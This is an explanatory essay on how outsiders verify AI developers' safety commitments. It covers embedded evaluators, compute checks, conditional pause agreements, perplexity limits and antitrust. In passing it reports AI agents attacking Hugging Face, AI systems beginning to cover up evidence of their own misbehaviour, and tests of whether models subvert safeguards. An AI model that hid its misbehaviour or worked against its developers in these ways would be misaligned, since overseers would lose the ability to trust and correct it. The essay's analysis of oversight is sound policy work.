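Outsiders have been seeing more of what happens inside AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The report assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions, not whether the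 companies kept every safety promise.

Access is of little use to outside investigators if they lack time to examine what they find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

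The records may also become less reliable. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their tools for observing AI as carefully as other critical security systems.

Some breaches are so small that only the company could find them. In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic discovered that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It now promises that about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the current policy, this review covers procedure and not outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report without assessing whether they should have approved it.

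### Counting chips

A very large training run is hard to hide because it needs so many chips. As a rough illustration, suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a run uses 40 percent of that capacity. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply, would then need about 32,000 chips for three months. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the run draws about 48 megawatts. Because such runs need so much hardware, researchers have looked to it for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the developer.

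| Check | What it can reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and cloud billing records | Who has enough chips for a large run | Exist, mostly in private hands |
| Satellite images and power permits | Where large data centres are and roughly how much power they can use | Exist |
| Reports to a government | The size of a run, as the developer counts it | Required in the EU above its threshold; the US order requiring them ended in January 2025 |
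| Inspections of data centres | Whether the machines match a register | Proposed |
| Monitoring built into chips or attached to them | Where chips are and what kind of work they do | Proposed, with much of the technology unproven |
| Rerunning part of a training run | Whether the developer's training records are genuine | Proposed |

In 2024, while the US order was still in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule on reporting the development of advanced models and computing clusters. METR sent the bureau suggestions on testing and security.

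The most detailed proposals are for governments that want to check on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each of six independent methods had a 20 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it about 74 percent of the time. But Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined cheats.

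An inspector can check a developer's training records by rerunning part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspector picks one stretch between copies at random, repeats the training from the copy at its start and checks that the result is close to the copy at its end. A developer that had invented its records would have trouble making them match the rerun. The inspector would need access to the data and the model, or a secure facility that could do the comparison without revealing either.

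Hardware checks are well suited to verifying a promise to limit the size of training runs. They are much less useful for a promise to pause one dangerous model, because the developer can use the same chips for other work. When OpenAI cut back its Astra work in August, it moved most of that capacity to other models, so someone monitoring only electricity use might not have noticed. Inspectors also can't tell what a model can do from the size of its training run, so hardware checks help establish whether a threshold has been crossed only if the threshold is an amount of computing.

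### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

GovAI points out that Anthropic's Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy addresses this by requiring external review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that it omits information a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a report is significantly redacted.

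The first condition, that a model is highly capable, is harder for anyone other than Anthropic to invoke. A model meets it only if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the threshold for automated research, so the review meant to check the company's judgment becomes compulsory only after the company has made that judgment. A review is not compulsory under this condition if Anthropic is merely unable to rule out a crossing. Anthropic's November declaration was based on expected future models, so it was unclear whether the next report would qualify. The trust can request a review of any report, even when this condition does not make one compulsory.

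Anthropic picks the reviewer in consultation with the board and with the trust's approval. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and everyone above them can't have one either, or a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Reviewers see the report with only legally necessary redactions, though Anthropic can divide its sections among several reviewers. Reviewers must keep confidential material secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

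These are strong terms for a voluntary policy, and Anthropic has sought reviews that the policy did not require. METR reviewed two sections of the August report, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. But the reviews are slow. METR published its comments on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after the cutoff date for the report's account of Anthropic's models.

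### Evaluators with office badges

Evaluators embedded in a company can look for what it left out of the finished reports that reviewers read. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside teams "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

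Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-level access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees can see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

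OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI conceded that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The table compares four other arrangements at the two companies.

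| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Its findings, if Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, using selected models, records and staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
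| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the work but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of the four is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The last omission matters most here because it leaves the second question unanswered. Amodei's original proposal included verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments".

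The evaluators' contact with staff is also limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The reason is that a casual remark may be mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. But the approved list discourages employees who know that the company broke a promise from speaking, and they are the ones who most need to.

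According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside work on safety. He doesn't claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, but he thinks they may make other staff more cautious. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that shortly before he left, he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

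OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The programme has some value, but it doesn't yet give anyone outside the company the access that Altman promised in September.

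### Who pays, who picks and who can publish

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research* page, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies sell model use. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can survive without any developer's money. But it still needs developers' cooperation to do this work, and a developer that disliked a report could offer less access next time.

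Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that industry sceptics point to many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and that safety organisations employ many former staff of the leading developers. The personal ties are harder to remove because few people outside those companies have the expertise needed for verification, so some overlap is probably unavoidable for now.

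Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, depends less on goodwill from safety researchers but has a clearer commercial interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard that a group of evaluators had argued for in an open letter, which was that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

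Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish, though they started with little. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood Research wrote a 61-page report for the company but published only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. By November, Apollo had the right to explain publicly how redactions and missing access limited its conclusions. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. Such disclosures let readers see when a result rests on incomplete evidence.

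Both companies still choose their own evaluators. Suppose two organisations are equally qualified on paper, but one detects 80 percent of breaches and the other 40 percent. The penalty needed in the pause example is 7.5 with the first and 15 with the second. A developer can therefore halve its expected penalty by choosing the second evaluator, even if both report honestly.

The White House Accord also leaves that choice to the companies. Its six signatories agreed at a meeting with officials in early December to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

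### A body that the developers don't hire

An industry standards body could take the choice of evaluator away from the company under review. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

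FINRA shows that industry funding need not rule out independence. Brokers fund it through fees, but no single broker can dismiss it or stop paying after a bad inspection. An AI body with the same arrangement would have less reason to please any one developer than an evaluator that depends on that developer for access. It might still be lenient towards all developers, especially if their executives ran it.

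OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. This would go further than the audits Illinois will require. Elon Musk has suggested instead that developers, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. By the earlier arithmetic, a rival that catches 80 percent of breaches but wrongly accuses 20 percent of honest developers deters no better than an evaluator that catches 60 percent and makes no false accusations.

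Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix what they find. FINRA has such tools because it can fine or expel brokers, and American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could still release its model.

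## Commitments conditional on what rivals do

A developer that pauses alone may lose its customers and its lead to a rival that continues. Under a conditional commitment, it promises to pause only while specified rivals also pause, so it can resume as soon as one of them does. This is less demanding than a unilateral promise, but each developer has to believe that the others will keep their word.

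### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have both reached a capability threshold. Each can hold there or race past it. The table uses made-up payoffs and gives A's first in each pair.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer does best when both hold, which is worth 4 to each, while racing against a rival that holds is worth only 3. Both may still race because each fears the other will. Racing is worth 2 to each if both race, and a developer that holds alone gets 0. If developer A thinks B will hold with probability p, holding is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding is therefore better only if p is above two-thirds. At 50 percent, holding is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so two developers that each put the odds there will both race, even though both would prefer that both hold.

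Now suppose that racing while B holds is worth 5 to A, perhaps because the winner could dominate the market. Racing then has an expected value of 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding however much A trusts B, so A will hold only if racing is penalized. A fine of 2 for racing while the other developer holds reduces the 5 to 3, and two-thirds confidence that B will hold is enough again. A smaller fine requires more trust, and a fine below 1 never works.

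An "I will if you will" commitment helps because it lets A's choice depend on B's. If A can see B start racing and respond immediately, A never gets the 0 from holding while B races. B then gets 4 for holding and 2 for racing, so B holds, even if racing without A noticing would have given it 5.

In practice A needs time to find out that B is racing. Suppose the payoffs, including the 5, arrive every month for a year, and B races secretly for three months before A notices and resumes. B gets 33, less than the 48 it would have got by holding. B gains from cheating only if it can hide it for more than eight months. But A gets 18, compared with 24 if both had raced from the start, so B's cheating can hurt A even when B also loses by it. If a three-month head start decides the race permanently, B keeps collecting 5 a month, for a total of 60, and A's right to resume is worth very little.

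### What developers would have to agree on

The developers would first have to specify who is in the group. Suppose A has four rivals, any of which could spoil the agreement by racing, and A thinks each is 90 percent likely to hold. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four hold is about 66 percent, just short of the two-thirds that A needs. A smaller group is easier to trust, but it leaves its members exposed to every capable developer outside it.

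A developer can also promise to stop only if a particular group of rivals stops too. If that group is unlikely to agree, the developer will probably never have to keep its promise, and outsiders can't tell whether it chose the group to avoid stopping or because it needs everyone in the group to stop. The developer would tell them more by naming the smallest group it would stop with.

If two developers each promise to stop racing only if the other does, both can keep their promises and still race indefinitely while each waits for the other. Treaties often solve this problem by taking effect once a set number of countries have ratified them. Developers could similarly name a date on which they would all stop, provided that every developer listed in the agreement had signed it.

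They would also need a common measure of when to stop and some proof that the others had stopped, which embedded evaluators might supply. They would need a rule for defection too. Letting everyone resume after one breach is simple, but a false alarm could then end the agreement. If each of four members has a 5 percent chance of facing a false accusation every three months, there is only a 44 percent chance of a year without one. A better rule might require an inspection first and release the others only if the accused developer refused or failed it.

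### The proposals of September

In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can't commit their employers to a slowdown, but within months several of the chief executives were using the same phrase.

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. According to Exame (2026), he urged extreme caution and favoured voluntary slowdowns until developers had common safety standards. Six days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) linked to the employees' letter and proposed an industry-wide plan. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet.

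Amodei uses "pacing" to mean leaving enough time to make each model safe, not halting training. He thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones might go wrong. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

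His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do in any case.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step is unilateral, and it is the one a developer gives up the least by taking alone. Amodei made the slowdown depend on others. The first step also makes the slowdown more believable, because evaluators who can see inside each company can tell its rivals whether it has slowed down.

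He preferred that a government impose the slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". But laws take time, so he wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

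### Four endorsements, several meanings

In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) lists the replies, which came the same day. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Ninety minutes later, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Berkowitz counts four companies as endorsing a slower pace, and Meta is not among them.

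Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this could still use its newest model internally to build the next one, which is the process Amodei wants to slow. Because Musk's promise differs from Amodei's, each company could believe it was keeping the agreement and that the other was breaking it.

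Altman explained his own position a few days later. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he also distinguished pacing from stopping, but accepted that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could. He thought pacing would be "well worth this cost". He wanted developers to do what they could on their own first, and said OpenAI would mainly need government help with international coordination.

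David Sacks, a former Trump official, effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. His test is a little unfair, because a developer in the two-player game may sincerely prefer that everyone hold and still refuse to hold alone. But a developer that never meant to slow down could give the same excuse. To tell the two apart, we would need to see what a developer does when its condition is met.

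In November, Amodei turned to legislation in his second essay, which outlines a law with five elements, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Developers would not have to trust each other's promises, because the government would punish anyone who broke the law. He also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and to leave developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

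Mowshowitz thinks Amodei should say clearly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might build AI first wouldn't apply to a pause they also observed. His answer would show which of his objections apply only to a unilateral pause.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

Pachocki made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He calls for common limits that developers commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once developers reached the milestone, they could move on to the next limit.

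Pachocki proposes an if-then commitment for a whole industry, but he names neither the first limit nor a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he also does not say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea eight days later, on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles. The first is that superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, should be limited in how far it exceeds human abilities, though the limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main test for the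 first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model.

In their post, Altman and Brockman describe almost exactly the problem in the two-player game. They write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They cite OpenAI's pause in September, which they say came at "a real competitive cost".

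They also write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. The statement doesn't specify what would count as surrendering control or who would decide. According to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

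| Proposal | Who would take part | Common measure | Who would check | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Frontier developers in democracies, then other countries | Limits on the rate of progress | Embedded evaluators | Regulation would cover developers that won't cooperate |
| Pachocki, 22 November | Frontier developers | Perplexity and other measures, with no figure | Not specified | Not specified |
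| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Every frontier developer | Perplexity and other evaluations, with no figure | Not specified | Not specified |

### Measuring a model by how well it predicts text

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it then predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 50 percent, as a geometric mean.

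GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which would correspond to 37 percent, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76, or 47 percent, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A limit in that range would therefore be a checkpoint before unknown abilities, and nobody could say in advance which danger it would help prevent.

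The measure gives developers a number, which is harder to argue about than whether a model could replace a researcher. It registers better training methods as well as larger computers. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, considers it much better than a limit on computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and broadly agrees that the measure is useful.

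But developers can't compare their scores directly, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total error of 200 on the logarithmic scale. The first developer's system splits the text into 250 tokens and the second's into 200. The first model then scores 0.80 per token and the second 1.00, so the second looks much worse. If developers had to stop once their score fell to 0.90, only the first would have to stop.

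Developers could fix this by dividing the error by the number of characters, which gives both models 0.20. Agreeing on which text to use is harder. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival's model trained on a different mix of code and ordinary writing would probably do worse on that sample even if it were just as capable overall. If the developers published a shared test instead, one of them could train on it, deliberately or by accident, and get a misleadingly good score. A neutral body could keep the text secret, but it would need access to every developer's unreleased models to run the test.

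PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks scores from different labs can't be compared directly. Pachocki concedes this but believes developers can find ways to compare their models if they agree to be open.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't capture the capabilities a model gains after pre-training. Developers can train a model to reason through a problem step by step, which makes it far more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

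A company that reached the limit could also move its researchers and chips from pre-training to later stages, and its models might continue to improve almost as fast. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measures. This would help, but those measures would have to detect dangerous abilities directly, using the doubtful tests that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

The score also becomes harder to interpret as models improve. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, Pachocki expects ever smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence. Developers that spaced their limits evenly, say every 0.05, would therefore allow a bigger jump in ability each time.

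### When competitors agree to slow down

Competition law makes it risky for developers to agree on any limit. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that each decide independently to slow down have not made an agreement. But "I will if you will" resembles an offer, and a rival that replies "then I will" has arguably accepted it. Statements that reassure a rival could therefore be used in court as evidence of an agreement.

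Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on pace. Altman said OpenAI didn't need one to begin. He may be right about steps OpenAI takes on its own, but those steps give it no assurance about what its rivals will do.

A lawsuit followed within about a week. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI, using the companies' public statements as evidence. This is only an allegation, and several executives praising the same essay does not amount to a contract. Even so, company lawyers now have a reason to advise against the specific public promises that would make a conditional commitment credible.

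Several critics think the law should stand in the way. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators becomes a competitive advantage if the state extends it to rivals that hadn't chosen it. The American Conservative warns that expensive rules would crush new companies. Olson reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have said a slowdown could freeze the leaders' advantage.

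A safety agreement can look like a cartel. In both, the members gain if they all hold back, and customers wait longer for better products. How well the comparison fits depends partly on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on some scale of ability and a follower's score 80. If everyone may improve by at most 10 points a year, the leader can keep its 20-point advantage for as long as the rule lasts, whereas a cap of 110 for everyone lets the follower catch up completely.

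This objection therefore applies more strongly to Amodei's limits on the rate of progress than to Pachocki's, under which developers stop at a fixed level until they reach a milestone. A fixed level is also easier on start-ups, whose models may be far below it. But it is harder on the leader, which loses its advantage as rivals catch up, so the companies best placed to propose a limit have a reason to prefer one on the rate of progress.

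A statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because developers would be following a law rather than an agreement among themselves. Legislators could also choose the kind of limit, though the companies would certainly lobby over it.

### Developers outside the agreement

Any agreement among the leading American companies leaves out developers that are catching up, many of them in China. Amodei accepts that this limits how far democracies can slow down. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he writes that if they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk".

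This is a tight limit if the lead is short. Suppose the group is six months ahead and slows to half speed while the follower keeps its pace. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. At three-quarters speed it lasts two years. In both cases the group has delayed its progress by six months, which is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

The group could get more time if its followers depend on copying it, because they would slow down too, as in Gan's simulations. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised copying, both of which Amodei supports, could also lengthen its lead. Mowshowitz thinks the existing lead is larger than Amodei supposes, and Alberto argues in a newsletter essay, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that the West could slow down without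 losing its dominance in AI because China is too far behind.

Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, are especially hard to include in the agreement. Olson reports that Chinese start-ups made most of the best open models and that some American companies use them to save money and depend less on the frontier developers. These companies might resist attempts to restrict Chinese models. An open-weight developer also can't suspend a model it has already released, so joining the agreement later would affect only its future models.

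The group must then decide how to respond when an outsider reaches the limit. If all members may resume, the agreement lasts only until the first outsider gets there. If they must keep waiting, they could fall behind developers with weaker safeguards. A compromise would let them match the outsider's capability but go no further until they reached the milestone. This would keep the most advanced models under the agreement without requiring its members to fall behind.

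### Washington and Beijing

The US government could grant the antitrust waiver and impose the penalty that developers can't create themselves, but President Trump rejected the slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in Ireland, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter" (The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*).

Beliefs like these make an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two players race. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control would be, and doubt about whether there is a prize. A larger advantage for the winner means fewer situations in which both would rationally pause. In the two-developer game, it raises the payoff from 3 towards 5 for a developer that races while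 its rival holds. Once that payoff reaches 5, trust alone can no longer help.

When the leader would pause but the follower would use the pause to race ahead, the same model suggests that the follower stops only if it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging. Cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. On this view, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with China may do more for an agreement than export controls, though the controls could still buy time.

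China's reaction was hostile too. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips while both countries slow down, so Chinese officials have some reason to doubt that he is offering equal terms.

Amodei ranks four possible agreements with China by difficulty. According to ABC News, the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the second would require countries to test models before release, and the third would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The New Indian Express reports that the hardest would be a full pause.

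The easiest agreement might survive with little verification, because neither government gains much by helping strangers build biological weapons. A speed limit needs far more verification. Amodei compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but satellites could count missiles. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It compares the limit instead to the 1963 test ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

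The two governments have so far agreed to talk. After President Xi's state visit in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could help one government find out whether a cyberattack came from an escaped AI system or from the other government. It doesn't limit what either country may build, though regular talks might eventually lead to one of Amodei's easier agreements.

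### Nothing in force yet

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known agreement among developers to limit the pace or capability of their models. Exame noted that Pachocki's essay announced neither an agreement between companies nor a rule in force, and in a post eight days later OpenAI was still asking other developers to make the commitment. Anthropic's Appendix A makes some delays depend on competitors, but it is one company's promise, and Anthropic judges whether the conditions apply. The White House Accord commits its signatories to controls and audits rather than a slower pace, and is at most morally binding.

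Altman has suggested that the accord could help, because its signatories agreed to develop safety standards and could discuss perplexity as part of that work. They could start by publishing their scores on an agreed text, which would be much easier than agreeing on a limit. Each developer would then learn whether its rivals return a small concession before having to risk a large one. OpenAI published its scores without waiting for anyone else, although they show competitors where it stands. When it did, Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from any other lab.
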